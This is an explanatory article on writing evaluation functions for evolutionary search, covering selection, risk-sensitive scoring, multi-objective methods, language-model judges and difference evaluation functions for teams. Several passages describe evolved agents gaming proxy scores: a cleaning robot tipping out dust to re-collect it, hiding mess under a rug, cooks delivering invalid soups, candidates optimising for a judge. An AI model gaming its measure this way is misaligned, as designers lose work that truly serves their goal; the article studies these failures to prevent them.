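# Specifying evaluation functions for evolutionary search so that evolved agents serve the designer's goal

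## How evolutionary search uses an evaluation function

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods for solving problems by repeated trial and selection, much as breeders improve livestock. The computer scores each candidate solution in a population, discards the low scorers, makes altered copies of the high scorers, and repeats the process, often for hundreds of generations. The idea dates from the 1950s. According to Eiben and Schoenauer's *Evolutionary Computing*, Fogel and Holland each independently developed a version in the United States during the 1960s, while Rechenberg and Schwefel developed a third in Germany. The field began to treat the three versions as one technology only in the early 1990s.

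A candidate can be anything that a computer can build and test, such as a timetable, a piece of code or an agent. An agent is a robot, game character or program that takes in observations and acts on them. The designer writes an evaluation function, often called a fitness function, that scores each candidate. According to the textbook chapter *What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?*, this function "defines what improvement means". The designer's goal is what the designer wants from the evolved agents, whether or not anyone has expressed it as a score. An agent can score well and still serve the goal badly.

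### The loop

The designer first picks a representation, meaning the data structure that stands for a candidate, for example a string of bits or a list of numbers. The computer fills the first population, usually at random, and runs the evaluation function on every member. Then the cycle starts:

1. Select parents, with a bias towards high scores.
2. Vary them. Recombination (or crossover) joins parts of two parents, and mutation makes a small random change to one candidate.
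3. Score the offspring.
4. Decide which candidates stay, since the population normally keeps a constant size.

The cycle stops when some candidate reaches a target score or the computing budget runs out. Eiben and Schoenauer estimate that scoring takes about 99% of the computation in most real problems.

Michalewicz's *Heuristic Methods for Evolutionary Computation Techniques* describes three common ways to select parents. Proportional selection makes each candidate's chance of becoming a parent proportional to its score. Ranking sorts the candidates by score and gives each rank a fixed probability, so the best might always get 0.15 and the second best 0.14, however far apart their scores are. Tournament selection draws a few candidates at random, usually two, and selects the one with the highest score.

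### Two generations with numbers

In an invented example, a designer wants robots that leave a floor clean and scores each one by the grams of dust that enter its bin during a test run. Each robot has four on/off switches, so four bits describe it. Switch 1 makes the robot follow the walls, which picks up 3 grams of dust. Switch 2 slows it down on carpet, for another 2 grams, and switch 3 sends it back over dusty patches, for 1 more. Switch 4 makes it tip 7 grams of old dust out of its bin and sweep 4 grams back up, which adds 4 to its score but leaves the floor 3 grams dirtier.

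In each generation, the two top scorers produce two children by swapping their last two switches. Mutation occasionally flips a switch, and the best four of the resulting six robots survive.

| Generation | Robot | Score (grams into the bin) | Grams removed from the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1100 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 0011 | 5 | −2 |
| 0 | 0110 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 0010 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1011 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 1100 | 5 | 5 |
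| 1 | 0011 | 5 | −2 |
| 1 | 0110 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1111 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 1011 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 1100 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0011 | 5 | −2 |

The first parents are 1100 and 0011, tied on 5 points. One is the best cleaner in the population and the other makes the floor worse, but the search treats them the same because their scores are equal. Their children are 1111 and 0000. Mutation flips the second switch in both, giving 1011 (8 points) and 0100 (2 points). The robots with 1 and 2 points drop out.

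In the next round, 1011 is one parent. There is another tie for the second parent, and a coin toss picks 1100. Their children are 1000 and 1111. Mutation turns 1000 into 1010, which scores 4 and drops out along with 0110. The other child, 1111, scores 10 and enters at the top.

The mean score rose from 3.5 to 5.25 to 7, so the search succeeded by its own measure, but the mean amount of dust removed was 1.75 grams at both the start and the end. The best possible cleaner, 1110, would remove 6 grams and score 6. If it appeared in generation 2, it would rank third, behind two robots that remove at most half as much dust.

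Deleting the right-hand column would not change any step of the calculation. That column exists only in the designer's mind. Michalewicz repeats an analogy that Sarle posted to an internet newsgroup in 1993, in which someone parachutes kangaroos into the Himalayas and every few years shoots the ones at low altitude. The kangaroos do not know that they are supposed to be looking for Everest, and the shooter selects them by altitude alone.

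*The Basics*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution* by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, shows the same narrowness in a loop of about a dozen lines of code. The program gets a set of candidates from the search method, runs the evaluation function on each, and returns a list of numbers. The search method receives no other information about the task. This is why a designer might expect to be able to swap one search method for another without changing the evaluation function, a property called modularity.

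Real runs work the same way with larger numbers. *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents* (2026) used a population of 30, with 5 parents per round, for 150 generations, and tested every candidate in 20 randomly configured trials. Its evaluation function was F = 0.9 × (worst trial) + 0.1 × (average trial), where each trial's score is the proportion of survival. The choice of weights affects which agents score higher. An agent that survives fully in 19 trials and not at all in the twentieth gets 0.095, while one that scores 60% in every trial gets 0.6. If the designers had used the plain average, the first agent would have scored 0.95 and ranked above the second, and the search would have bred from different agents.

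### Controllers and search methods

A neural network usually controls the agents in this field. The network takes a list of observations, multiplies and adds them using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and outputs actions. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes a standard test task in which the network controls a simulated two-legged walker on rough ground, taking in 24 sensor readings and outputting 4 motor forces. The network's structure can stay fixed while the search looks for good weights.

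Genetic algorithms follow the pattern of the robot example: strings of symbols, crossover between parents, a little mutation. Evolution strategies work on lists of real numbers. In a simple version the computer keeps a centre point μ, scatters candidates z₁ … z_N around it with normally distributed noise of width σ, and moves the centre towards the ones that scored well. Natural evolution strategies use every score, good or bad, to compute the move:

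μ ← μ + α · (1/N) · Σ F(zᵢ)(zᵢ − μ)/σ²

Here F is the evaluation function and α is a step size. If μ = 0, σ = 1, and two candidates at +1 and −1 score 5 and 1 respectively, the centre moves by 2α towards the better one. This update depends on the size of the scores, whereas ranking uses only their order.

Reinforcement learning improves an agent while it acts. The agent receives rewards, typically at every time step, and adjusts its weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The reward function corresponds to the evaluation function in evolutionary search, although an evolutionary method needs only the total at the end of a run. Researchers also combine the two methods. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) trained each of 150 agents by reinforcement learning for 1,000 episodes, scored it over 100 more, and selected the top 10%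 as parents.

The newest variant evolves computer programs and uses a large language model to write the changes. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system of that name. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function, the model proposes edits to programs that have scored well, and the system runs and scores each result. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which applies the system to 67 mathematical problems, emphasizes that the parent program and the user's advice inform these edits, whereas ordinary mutation is blind. By October 2026, the proposer could also be a persistent agent that runs its own experiments between formal evaluations, as in *AgenticEvolve* (2026).

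Unlike in the robot example, a prompt can describe the goal in plain words, so some knowledge of the goal can reach the variation step directly rather than through the score. Selection still depends on the score, so *EvoMaestro* (2026) limits the approach to problems where the solution is an executable program and a "sufficiently reliable metric" can score it automatically.

### Three places where the goal can go missing

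The global evaluation function, written G, scores the whole system and is the designer's formal statement of the goal. The robots did not serve their designer's goal because their G, grams put into the bin, was a poor measure of a clean floor. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, part of the AlphaEvolve documentation, warns that the system will optimise a badly weighted proxy at the expense of the actual goal. How closely G can match the goal depends on the task. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) names tuning code for graphics processors as an especially active area, and there running time is close to what the designer wants. A clean floor, or a game character that behaves believably, is much harder to put into a number.

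When several agents work together, selection can also miss the designer's goal because it needs a score for each agent, the agent evaluation function g, and a high g does not guarantee a high global score G. *The Basics* gives the example of a simulated ant colony in which a different neural network controls each ant. If selection favours the ants that do best for themselves, after enough generations the colony is full of ants that care only about their own well-being. The chapter instead proposes optimising the sum over the colony. This aligns the ants with the colony, but one ant's behaviour hardly changes a total that thousands of others contribute to. Difference evaluation functions, which score an agent by how much G would change without it, are meant to solve both problems.

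Individual scores remain common in current work. In *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), a simulation of competing cells, a living cell's score is its lifetime, plus 10 for each reproduction, plus a small term for energy. Population size is not part of the score. The paper states that this score does not directly measure how robust a population is, and it tests the saved controllers separately in competitions and survival trials.

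Even a score that accurately reflects the designer's goal measures an agent only in the conditions where it was tested, so the selected agent may not serve that goal in other conditions. In the two-legged walker task, each trial uses new random terrain, and the task counts as solved when an agent averages above 300 points over 100 trials. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* reports that when a single trial decided each candidate's score, the best agent averaged only 220 to 230 over 100 new trials, because weak walkers had been selected after trials on easy terrain. When candidates were scored by the same criteria but averaged over 16 trials, the final agent passed 300, though each evaluation took 16 times as much computation.

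Fresh test conditions help, but it matters whether they are new only to each learning agent or also change across generations. *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026) averages scores over ten trials and draws new random seeds every 50 generations, so that agents cannot adapt to particular episodes. In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, agents are tested on seeds they never met while learning, but those seeds stay the same for all 400 generations of a run. Selection can therefore still gradually favour agents that happen to suit them.

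### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show that an evaluation function has a given property for every agent and search method that meets stated assumptions. Whether a particular simulator or team meets those assumptions is beyond what theory can show, and it often doesn't predict how fast a search will make progress.

Controlled experiments can show cause and effect because they change one thing, such as the evaluation function, and keep the rest the same. They need many repetitions because chance affects nearly every step. In *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents*, for example, 112 of more than 2,000 runs with identical settings produced an agent with a perfect score. Eiben and Schoenauer call the result of a single run meaningless and say that more than 15 independent runs are typical. The three runs per condition in *Neuroevolution Arena* are few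 by that standard. Most such experiments also use small simulated worlds, and how far their results apply to larger systems is a matter of judgement.

Breeding experiments apply selection to living animals. Nobody programmed the link between the animals' genes and their behaviour, so a result cannot be a quirk of a simulator. But generations are long and few, natural selection acts alongside the experimenter's selection, and an animal population starts with inherited variation that has no exact counterpart in software.

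A case report describes an evolved agent that scored well but missed the designer's goal. One good report is enough to prove that such a failure is possible, and it often shows how the failure came about. Case reports can't be used to estimate how often these failures happen, because people write up only the surprising runs.

Systems in use provide evidence about real tasks and users, usually without a comparison group. The fullest example is *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. It can show what problems experts run into when they write evaluation functions, including scores that rise without real progress, but not how often a different evaluation function would have prevented those problems. The researchers also work at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaEvolve.

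## Theory: turning a designer's goal into a score

An evolved agent produces a spread of outcomes. The same robot cleans one room well and gets stuck in the next, so a designer who wants to rank robots has to rank these spreads. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, gives the conditions under which the designer can rank them by assigning one number to each outcome.

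### Expected utility as a score

In this theory an agent amounts to a lottery L, meaning a list of possible outcomes x₁ … xₙ with probabilities p₁ … pₙ. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, and the lottery's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(L) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ)

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to the theory, lists them:

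- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if L₁ is at least as good as L₂, and L₂ at least as good as L₃, then L₁ is at least as good as L₃.
- Continuity: if L₂ lies between L₁ and L₃, some chance mixture of L₁ and L₃ is exactly as good as L₂.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

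The designer can multiply u by a positive constant or add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, without changing which agent wins. Other changes can alter the winner, even if they keep the outcomes in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. Suppose getting wet is worth 0, carrying an umbrella 5, and walking dry without one 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the values are 2, 4 and 8 instead, the outcomes stay in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

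The theorem guarantees that a suitable score exists but doesn't show how to find it. To find it, the designer has to know their own preferences between gambles, such as whether a robot that cleans the whole floor half the time and otherwise does nothing is as good as one that always cleans 40% of it. The score also can't reflect anything missing from the description of outcomes. For example, if outcomes are described only in grams of dust, a broken vase has no effect on u.

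### What an average assumes about risk

Most evaluation functions average a score over a set of test scenarios. This average estimates expected utility if each score is a utility and the scenarios occur as often in testing as in use. In practice, designers tend to average something easy to count, which makes selection risk-neutral in that quantity.

In a hypothetical test, two delivery robots work for four days, the last of them stormy. Robot A delivers 16 parcels on each calm day and none in the storm. Robot B delivers 10 every day.

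| Evaluation function | Robot A | Robot B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of parcels | 12 | 10 | A |
| Mean square root of the number of parcels | 3 | 3.16 | B |
| Parcels on the worst day | 0 | 10 | B |

The square root is concave, so each extra parcel adds less to the score than the one before. Expected utility theory represents risk aversion in this way. The score still depends on how common storms are. If they come on one day in a hundred, A's score rises to 3.96, above B's, while the worst-day rule selects B however rare storms become.

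The worst-day rule breaks the axioms of continuity and independence. Because it breaks independence, adding a fifth day on which no robot could deliver anything would give both robots a worst-day score of 0, although their means would still differ. So a designer who selects on the worst case needs to know that every test can be passed, though not how often each scenario occurs.

The communication study described earlier mixed the two rules, giving the average a weight of only 0.1. This resembles a rule described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy for people who distrust their own probabilities. They combine the expected utility under their best estimate with the lowest expected utility under any probabilities they consider possible. The weight on the best estimate reflects their confidence in it. On this reading, a weight of 0.1 means that the designers had little confidence that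 their trials were representative of what the agents would meet.

Philosophers disagree about whether caution belongs in the utility function or in the rule for combining outcomes. Suppose one coffee drinker can't tolerate more than one cup, while another enjoys every cup equally but badly wants a guaranteed minimum. Both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two, and expected utility theory can represent both only with a concave utility function. Matthew Rabin's calibration theorem (2000) shows that, under expected utility theory, someone who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. A score curve that a designer tunes on small differences could likewise be too cautious about large ones, which is a reason to put the caution in the combining rule instead. The usual objection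 to such rules is that people who follow them may abandon their plans partway through a series of choices, but this seems less serious for a function that only ranks finished test results.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a rule between the mean and the worst case. It averages only the worst part of the results, typically the worst tenth. With 64 tests, that means the six largest losses plus 0.4 of the seventh, divided by 6.4. Cui and Niu (2026), in *CVaR-RMD*, compared several rules inside the same evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrote programs for packing bins, routing vehicles and scheduling jobs. They ran each search 15 times and tested the winning programs on new problems. Lower figures are better:

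| Losses combined by | Mean loss | Mean of worst tenth | Largest loss | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.47 | 10.03 | 15.72 | 2.3% |
| Worst case | 6.61 | 9.62 | 14.32 | 1.3% |
| CVaR | 6.45 | 9.50 | 14.55 | 1.4% |

Selection on the worst case gave the fewest failures and the highest mean loss. CVaR prevented nearly as many failures without measurably raising mean loss, since a difference of 0.02 is smaller than the variation between searches. But the designer has to choose the fraction to average. Averaging the worst 5% raised mean loss to 6.57, and averaging the worst 20% raised the failure rate to 1.8%.

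*Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* (Pagliuca and Nolfi, 2018) lists further options for evolved neural networks, such as minimising the variation in performance between conditions. Variation can't be the whole score, because an agent that does equally badly on every test has no variation. The paper also points out that testing an agent in every possible condition is feasible only when few things can vary. All these rules therefore work from a sample, and a rare disaster that never occurs in the sample has no effect on the mean, the worst case or CVaR.

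### Several aims at once

Designers usually want more than one thing. Suppose a search has produced three cleaning robots, and the designer cares about the percentage of dust they remove and the percentage of the time they stay below a noise limit. Robot P scores 90 for dust and 20 for quiet, Q scores 50 and 50, and R scores 20 and 90. Four common methods treat them differently:

| Method | What the designer fixes beforehand | Selected |
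|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A weight of 0.6 for dust and 0.4 for quiet | P, with 62 against 50 for Q and 48 for R |
| Hard constraint | At least 40 for quiet, then as much dust as possible | Q |
| Strict priority | Quiet first, with dust only as a tie-breaker | R |
| Pareto selection | Only the list of aims | P, Q and R all stay |

A weighted sum requires an exchange rate between aims. Here one point of dust is worth 1.5 points of quiet, and the rate never changes, so enough dust can make up for any amount of noise. The total doesn't show when this has happened. Converting every aim into money doesn't avoid the problem, because *Applying Evolutionary Algorithms Successfully* (2021) notes that this is another weighted sum.

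The same guide describes a geometrical limit that keeps some good compromises, such as Q, from scoring highest, whatever the weights. If w is the weight on dust, P scores 20 + 70w and R scores 90 − 70w, so at least one of them always scores 55 or more, while Q always scores 50. A designer who prefers balance could multiply the two scores instead, which gives Q 2,500 and P and R 1,800 each.

A hard constraint requires a threshold. Once a robot meets it, being quieter doesn't improve its score, so Q would rank above a robot that removes 49% of the dust in complete silence. If every early candidate fails the constraint, the search also has no basis for ranking them. For this reason, designers often replace the constraint with a penalty, but they then have to choose its size, which is again an exchange rate. Cui and Niu gave a loss of 25 to any run that crashed, timed out or returned an invalid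 solution. In other tests, the failure rate was 1.7% with a penalty of 20 and 1.3% with a penalty of 30, and the mean loss was about the same.

Under a strict priority order, no gain on dust makes up for the slightest loss of quiet. A robot that scores 90 for quiet and 20 for dust beats one that scores 89 and 100. This violates continuity, because any chance of a worse result on the first aim outweighs everything on the second. If both scores are whole percentages, the designer can still express the order as one number, 101 × quiet + dust, but with arbitrarily fine measurements no weight is large enough. A strict priority order suits a first aim with only a few possible values, such as pass or fail. Otherwise exact ties are rare, so the second aim hardly affects selection.

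Pareto selection does not need an exchange rate between aims. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The search keeps every candidate that no other dominates, and these candidates form the Pareto front. The resulting ordering is incomplete, since it does not rank P, Q and R against each other.

Decision theorists have studied the same situation in people with incomplete preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a person to a committee whose members each have a different utility function. Isaac Levi's rule allows only options that some member ranks first, which are P and R if each member represents one set of weights. Robert Aumann's rule also allows Q, because it excludes an option only if all members prefer the same alternative to it. Pareto selection follows Aumann's rule here, so it keeps compromises that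 a weighted sum would discard.

Someone still has to choose from the Pareto front, for reasons the score doesn't include. Fronts also become larger and harder to survey as the number of aims grows. *Applying Evolutionary Algorithms Successfully* recommends Pareto selection for new, poorly understood problems, and advises merging some of the aims into a weighted sum when there are more than three. Jakob and Blume (2022), in *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum*, question the method's predominance for tasks with more than four aims and for automated tasks that recur with small changes. In a recurring task, the designer often already knows the desired compromise, and there may be nobody present to choose.

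Pareto selection determines how the aims combine, but each aim still needs a rule for combining its scores across scenarios. *MORSE* (2025), a method for evolving supply-chain policies, keeps a Pareto front over profit, transport emissions and lead time. It adds conditional value at risk (CVaR) because a good expected return doesn't protect a company from rare, severe events.

### Goals that people recognise but cannot write down

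All of these methods assume the designer can list and measure the aims. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, argues that evolutionary computation has no procedure for writing a complete fitness function for an agent that deals with people, because what people want depends on common sense, moral intuitions and cultural norms. Forbidding every possible accident one by one is tedious at best.

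Interactive evolution replaces the evaluation function with a person. The computer displays the candidates, and the ones the person likes become the parents of the next generation. The designer only has to recognise a good candidate on sight, but anything the display doesn't show, such as an agent's behaviour in another room, can't influence the choice.

The main limit is human fatigue. One run of the communication study took about 90,000 trials, and watching ten seconds of each would take a person 250 hours. Interactive runs therefore use small populations and few generations, or share the work among many people. Sharing brings back the problem of several aims, since people may want different things.

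A surrogate model can reduce the work further. People, or a slow and accurate test, score a sample of candidates, and the designer trains a model to predict those scores. The search then uses the predictions, sends some new candidates back to be scored by the original method, and retrains the model on the results. Lehman considers surrogates that select which candidates to send back especially promising, because the original method is then used where it helps most. He also suggests training a model to score an agent from the record of what it sensed and did.

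To train a model that scores candidates, the designer needs to know which features of a candidate matter and needs enough scored examples. The score's omissions are harder to identify than a formula's, because they are whatever the model failed to learn. Selection makes this worse by moving the population towards candidates unlike the training examples, where the model's predictions are least reliable.

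A designer can also score every candidate with an easily measured proxy and check a few with a test that takes more effort. In Lehman's example of a cleaning robot, the accurate test is to measure how dirty the carpet is before and after cleaning. The proxies are a quick look at the room, which a robot could satisfy by hiding the mess under a rug, and the amount of dirt the robot picks up, which it might increase by knocking over a plant.

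The number of candidates to check depends on how far down the proxy can rank a good one, which the designer seldom knows in advance. In the dust-bin example at the start, the best possible cleaner would have ranked third, so a carpet test would have found it only by including at least the top three robots. A low proxy score never rules out a candidate with certainty, so it makes sense to use some of the more resource-intensive tests on low scorers too.

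### Language models as authors and judges

Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models to write evaluation functions as code. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol to repair the reward programs for training two simulated cooks by reinforcement learning. The model could change the rewards for intermediate steps, but the final choice between programs depended only on the task return, which in the kitchen tasks was 20 points for each valid soup delivered. In effect, the model wrote the training signal while people kept control of the global evaluation function G.

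That separation was useful. The simulator's own reward program gave the cooks credit for picking up any cooked soup, and after training with it, all 407 soups they delivered in 150 test episodes were invalid. The model's best program reached a return of 87.2 in that kitchen, against 65.6 for a hand-designed reward, although with five training runs each the difference could be due to chance. The model reached that return with a diagnostic tool that measured which actions each program favoured. Without the tool, it reached only 37.3. The researchers had to build the tool separately for each task, and for the kitchens this meant specifying which actions were useful, so the designer's knowledge still went into the process, through the tool rather than the reward program.

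*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) also withholds the task description. A model that handles text and images wrote ten reward programs, and the researchers trained agents on each. The model then compared frames from pairs of agents to judge which was doing better, in a tournament of up to five rounds. It revised or dropped programs based on the results, without seeing the true task score.

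The system outperformed the methods the researchers compared it with, most clearly where agents had to discover hidden parts of the environment. This could help a robot explore before anyone has given it a task. But the researchers note that the same behaviour can fit several objectives, and a judge without a task description has to rely on its training data to infer what success looks like. Test environments tend to have a conventional goal that a model can infer, but a designer with an unusual goal would have to state it.

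*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lets the designer describe the goal in words. One language model splits the description into yes-or-no requirements, such as whether a chart has a title. A second model judges which requirements each candidate meets, and the candidate's score is the fraction met. A third model uses the second model's comments to revise the better candidates. On a software benchmark, this method met 61.9% of requirements, compared with 39.9% for the best rival system.

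Selection may not explain all of the improvement, because the judge was a stronger model than the one writing the solutions, and its comments alone could have helped. On two other benchmarks the judge also gave the final scores, so gains there show that candidates got better at scoring well with the judge. Zhao and colleagues name this as a risk.

The score is a sum with equal weights, so meeting other requirements can offset a serious failure. With ten requirements, a program that meets nine but deletes the user's files scores 0.9 and ranks above a harmless program that meets eight. A designer who cares about the files needs to check that the model included protecting them in its list of requirements, and then make that requirement a hard constraint.

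Judges can also compare candidates in pairs. *AutoSG* (2026), a system that generates optimisation programs, does this because scores given one at a time tend to inflate. It converts the comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Using these ratings means assuming that the comparisons reflect a single scale of quality. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its preferences are intransitive and no utility function represents them, but one candidate will still get the highest rating. That candidate may also be poor, since comparisons within a population don't show whether any member is good enough.

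*A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) reports that language-model judges sometimes agree with people as well as people agree with each other. This supports using a judge on material similar to what was compared, but it is weaker support for using one to drive a search, which continually produces new material and retains whatever the judge scores highest. *AutoSG* relies even more on its judge, which ranks programs without running them on test problems, so the score excludes their measured performance.

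## Theory: giving each agent in a team its own evaluation function

For a team, the global evaluation function G scores the members' joint performance, but selection has to choose between individual controllers. Agogino and Tumer, in *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Evolving Coordination*, compare three approaches. The first treats the whole team as one candidate, but the number of possible teams is enormous, and selection discards a good agent along with a bad team. The second gives each agent its own population of controllers and scores every controller by G. The third keeps the separate populations but scores each agent's controllers by an evaluation function g written for that agent.

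David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who worked at NASA, developed the theory of how to choose g. Their paper *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) considers large groups of learning agents with little or no central control, such as satellites or the routers of a data network. The designer already has a G and needs individual scores that lead to a high G when each agent tries to raise its own score. *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems* (Agogino and Tumer, 2004) applied the theory to evolutionary search.

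### Factoredness and learnability

Let z stand for everything that happens in a test, including the behaviour of every agent. The function gᵢ for agent i is factored if, for any two states z and z′ that differ only in what agent i does,

gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′)

A change by agent i alone therefore raises that agent's score only if it also raises G. The change may still lower other agents' scores.

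Wolpert and Tumer prove that the factored functions are exactly those of the form

gᵢ = Φ(behaviour of the others, G)

where Φ increases with G. The designer can add or subtract any amount that depends on the other agents, but agent i's own behaviour can affect the score only through G.

Learnability measures how strongly an agent's score depends on its own behaviour compared with the behaviour of others:

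Λᵢ = (average size of the change in gᵢ when only agent i changes) / (average size of the change in gᵢ when only the others change)

This is a signal-to-noise ratio. If it is low, a controller's score mostly reflects which teammates it happened to have.

In general, no score can be both fully factored and perfectly learnable. Wolpert and Tumer show this with an example in which the first agent chooses a number x, the second chooses a number y, and G = x · y. A perfectly learnable score for the first agent would depend on x alone. But raising x raises G when y is positive and lowers it when y is negative, so no function of x alone can be factored.

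### The selfish score and the team score

Agogino and Tumer's test problem is a team of rovers that observe sites on a plane. Only the nearest rover to a site counts, and it earns the site's value V divided by its squared distance δ from the site. The published version also sums over time steps and sets a minimum distance, so that a rover parked on a site doesn't earn an infinite score. For a single time step,

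G = Σ over sites of V / (δ of the nearest rover)

The selfish score P gives a rover credit for every site as if it were alone:

Pᵢ = Σ over sites of V / (δ of rover i)

In an invented example, site 1 is worth 100 and site 2 is worth 40. Rover A is at squared distances of 10 from site 1 and 100 from site 2. Rover B moves away from site 2 and towards site 1:

| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
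| B's squared distances to sites 1 and 2 | 20 and 10 | 12 and 40 |
| B's P | 100/20 + 40/10 = 9 | 100/12 + 40/40 = 9.33 |
| G | 100/10 + 40/10 = 14 | 100/10 + 40/40 = 11 |
| G without B | 100/10 + 40/100 = 10.4 | 10.4 |
| G minus G without B | 3.6 | 0.6 |

Rover A is still nearer to site 1, so B's approach adds nothing there, and the team loses most of the value of site 2. Yet selection on P would favour the move. P has infinite learnability because A's actions can't change B's score, but the example shows that P isn't factored.

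Selfish scores can fail in this way even when G is their sum. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of road traffic, where each driver is scored on how quickly they arrive and G is the sum of those scores. Each driver's choice of route also slows other drivers down, so roads can jam even when every driver minimises their own journey time.

Scoring every agent by G avoids this conflict, much as breeders do when they select hens by the output of the whole cage. G is factored by definition, but its learnability tends to fall as the team grows, as in the ant colony described earlier.

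### The difference evaluation function

Any factored score is G adjusted by something that depends only on the other agents, so the designer can look for an adjustment that removes as much of their influence as possible. An obvious choice is to subtract the value G would have without agent i. This gives the difference evaluation function:

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Here z₋ᵢ is the part of the state that agent i doesn't affect, and cᵢ is a fixed default that replaces the rest. The default can stand for the agent's absence.

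The proof that D is factored takes one line. If z and z′ differ only in what agent i does, the subtracted term is the same in both, so

Dᵢ(z) − Dᵢ(z′) = G(z) − G(z′)

In the rover example, both G and B's D fall by 3 when B moves.

Computing D can also require less information than computing G. A site adds nothing to a rover's D if another rover is nearer. Each remaining site adds the rover's own contribution minus what the second-nearest rover would have contributed. Before its move, B was nearest only to site 2, so its D was 40/10 − 40/100 = 3.6.

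D improves learnability most in big systems where most agents don't affect each other's contributions. Suppose a third rover works at distant sites and its contribution varies between 0 and 20. That variation enters G in full but cancels out of B's D. Wolpert and Tumer make the same point about an economy, where the effect of one person in Los Angeles on national output hardly depends on what another person in Peoria, Illinois, does. In the rover experiments, covered in a later section, D outperformed both G and P.

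Researchers have applied the same subtraction to teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning method that credits each agent with the change in the team's result when that agent is removed and the others stay fixed. Under a shared reward, an agent that contributes nothing receives as much as the partner that solves the problem. The subtraction is meant to discourage this free-riding.

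### What to subtract

*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (Tumer and Wolpert, 2003) describes a family of factored scores. To compute an agent's score, the designer subtracts some function of the other agents' behaviour from G and may multiply the result by a positive constant.

The wonderful life utility replaces the agent's behaviour with one fixed alternative, so it is the D defined above. The name refers to Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never been born.

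The aristocrat utility is G minus the average of G over all the moves the agent could have made, with the other agents' moves held fixed. It is positive if the agent's actual move was better for the team than its average move would have been.

Suppose rover B can stop at squared distances of 20 and 10 from the sites, as before, or at 20 and 20, which is never better. Rover A is either near the sites, at squared distances of 10 and 100, or far away, at 100 and 160.

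| B's position | A's position | G | B's P | B's D (B absent) | B's aristocrat utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | Near | 14 | 9 | 3.6 | +1 |
| 20 and 20 | Near | 12 | 7 | 1.6 | −1 |
| 20 and 10 | Far | 9 | 9 | 7.75 | +1 |
| 20 and 20 | Far | 7 | 7 | 5.75 | −1 |

The aristocrat column assumes that B's two positions are equally likely. When A is near, for example, the average of G is 13, so B's scores are +1 and −1.

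B's choice changes G and D by 2 each. When B is in its better position, A's choice changes G by 5 and D by 4.15, so the learnability in that state is 0.4 for G and 0.48 for D. The gain is small because these two rovers compete for the same sites. The aristocrat utility removes A's influence completely here, though it won't always do so. Tumer and Wolpert show that, under certain approximations, it has the highest learnability of any score in the family.

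Its drawback is the computation the average requires. In evolutionary search, a "move" may be an entire neural network, so averaging over a population of ten networks could mean nine more test runs for each agent. A well-chosen default can achieve some of the same effect with less computation. If the default is that B stops at 20 and 20, rather than being absent, B's D is 2 in the better position and 0 in the worse one, wherever A is. Every fixed default keeps D factored, so the designer can choose one that makes D more learnable.

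### When an agent affects its teammates

The proof that D is factored requires the subtracted term to be independent of agent i. Removing the agent from the record of a test may not make the term independent, because the record of its teammates can still reflect its influence on them.

Suppose A would normally stay near the sites, but B's driving makes A turn back. With B in its better position, G falls from 14 to 9. If the designer deletes B from the record and leaves A's recorded path unchanged, B's D rises from 3.6 to 7.75. B gets a higher score for making the team worse, because its contribution looks larger when A is away from the sites.

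Wolpert and Tumer avoid this by applying the default to everything the agent affects, which here includes A's path. The resulting score is factored, but it removes less of the noise. If an agent affects every part of the system, D equals G minus a constant.

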